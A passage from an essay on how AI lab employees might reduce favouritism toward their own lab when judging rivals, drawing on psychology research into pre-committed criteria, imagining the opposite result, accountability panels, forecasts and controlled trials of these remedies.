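Lab staff can also choose their criteria after seeing how each lab performs. An employee might score her own lab 8 out of 10 for outside testing and 5 for published documents, and score a rival 5 and 8. If she gives testing 70% of the weight, her lab wins by 7.1 to 5.9. If she gives documents 70%, the rival wins by the same margin. Both weightings are defensible, so she can reach the verdict she prefers without misstating any facts.

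Other experiments support setting criteria in advance. Axt and To report a contest between 30 ways to reduce favouritism towards attractive people in a mock admissions task. Asking participants to commit to specific criteria beforehand was among the most successful, whether the researchers supplied the criteria or participants wrote their own.

A lab could turn this into a routine for discussing industry news. One person would remove the names from a description of a launch or lobbying proposal, and colleagues would write down a verdict and their reasons before learning which lab was involved. They could change the verdict afterwards only by naming a fact about the lab that justified the change. For acts too famous to disguise, a team could write its criteria in advance, such as what counts as adequate outside testing before the next round of launches.

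Staff could still choose criteria that suit their employer, since they already know which labs publish most and which test longest. Axt and To raise a similar problem with lending. A bank officer who commits to judging applicants by payment history may still disadvantage Black applicants, because past discrimination has affected their credit records.

One way to reduce a double standard is to have both sides choose the criteria together. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, consider how American intelligence agencies get blamed both for missing threats and for raising false alarms. They want Democrats and Republicans to agree on performance measures clear enough to reassure both parties that nobody has politicised the estimates. Similarly, researchers from two rival labs could agree, before either lab's next launch, on what a responsible launch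 requires.

### Imagining the opposite result

People can also check a judgment by asking whether they would have made it if the evidence had pointed the other way. Lord, Lepper and Preston tested this in *Considering the opposite* (1984), in two experiments with 150 participants in all. One examined how people evaluate evidence about social issues, and the other examined how they test their impressions of someone's personality.

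In the experiment on social issues, some participants considered whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion. Others were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. According to MacCoun, considering the opposite result eliminated the bias, but trying to be unbiased did not. This is probably because people who already think they are being fair don't know what to do differently when told to be fair, whereas a specific question gives them something to do.

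If an outside assessment ranks Anthropic's safeguards above OpenAI's and an OpenAI researcher is inclined to dismiss it because it relied on published documents, she should ask whether she would have raised that objection if OpenAI had come first. An Anthropic researcher could ask the same about a test in which OpenAI's model beat Anthropic's. A lab could require a written answer to this question before anyone speaking for the company criticises a competitor.

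This remedy has less direct support than fixing criteria, because Axt and To knew of no study that had closely applied it to prejudice or discrimination between groups. *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, an experiment on police investigations with 293 participants, tested a related method. Encouraging people to try to disprove their beliefs did not help them judge an innocent suspect's guilt more accurately. The researchers suspect that their instructions were too brief to overcome an entrenched bias and that a structured process repeated over time would work better.

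### Having to justify a judgment

Many organisations try to improve decisions by making people answer for them. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews a large body of research on when this reduces bias, makes no difference or makes bias worse.

Axt and To cite experiments in which accountability reduced group bias. In those with arbitrary groups, students who expected to justify their decisions showed less favouritism when they shared out hypothetical rewards. In another, students judged whether a fellow student was guilty of assault, and accountability reduced their bias against Hispanic people.

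People who have to answer to an audience can save effort by agreeing with it if they know what it thinks. If they don't know, and haven't already committed themselves, they are more likely to anticipate objections and criticise their own reasoning. *Do the Right Thing* tested professional staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes encouraged them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they felt they had to answer to, rather than the most accurate information.

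Amodei has told Anthropic employees what he thinks of OpenAI, so they would have a reason to judge an OpenAI launch more harshly if they had to justify their opinion to him. OpenAI employees might feel similar pressure if they had to defend a favourable view of Anthropic to Altman. A review panel of colleagues could also increase the bias, since MacCoun reports that groups often amplify a bias their members share.

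A better panel would include outsiders and people who had worked at other labs. Staff would know from the start that they would have to explain their reasons to the panel, and its members would keep their opinions to themselves until staff had done so.

The panel would also have to decide what to hold people accountable for. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, distinguish accountability for how people reach a judgment from accountability for whether it turns out to be right. They warn that checking the process can become an empty ritual in which colleagues approve one another's work. Rewarding results can lead people to manipulate them. When managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose, they altered the timing of shipments to produce steady growth.

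Forecasts could make lab staff accountable for results. Employees would estimate the chance that each new model, from their own lab or a rival, would cause a serious security incident within six months. Suppose Lab A's staff gave their own launches an average chance of 5% and Lab B's 30%, but 10% of each lab's launches led to incidents. Both errors would have favoured Lab A. This would reveal bias without requiring agreement on what "responsible" means. However, labs launch few major models and might not disclose every incident, so it could take years to collect enough cases.

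### Warnings, payments and evidence of inconsistency

Warning people about bias seems to do little. In the admissions task, participants who learned about factors that could bias them, such as an applicant's attractiveness, discriminated as much as those who weren't warned. Promising to donate to a charity of their choice for accurate decisions didn't help either. Paying American partisans worked better, but the payment was for guessing how their opponents saw themselves.

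Axt and To think that people often want to be fair but don't know how much to correct their judgments, or in which direction. A lab could tell its staff by running the two-lab experiment. Telling an Anthropic team "You rated this launch 2 points lower when we said that OpenAI did it" is more useful than a general talk about bias, even if part of that gap turns out to be justified.

Showing people that they have broken their own rule can have a lasting effect. In research that Axt and To describe, participants who opposed blaming a whole group for the acts of a few were shown that they were doing this to Muslims. They then blamed Muslims less, and still blamed them less a year later. Researchers could similarly ask lab staff whether competitive pressure excuses a rushed launch, and then show them their earlier answers to that question about their own lab and a rival.

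### Testing a remedy in a lab

Tetlock and Mellers want organisations to test new forms of accountability in stages, through controlled field trials, before relying on them. Labs could do the same with any of these practices. For example, they could randomly assign half the participants in a two-lab experiment to write down their criteria first, then check whether that half had a smaller own-lab gap.

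Such a trial would need many more people than the original experiment. If each person rated one act, researchers would need about 800 people in each of four groups, or 3,200 in all, to detect a fall in the gap from 0.4 to 0.2 standard deviations. If each person rated ten acts, about 320 people would give the same number of ratings.

A lab could run a smaller version on its own staff. But without ratings from the rival's staff, it couldn't tell whether a narrower gap meant its employees had become fairer or had started to overlook a real difference between the companies.
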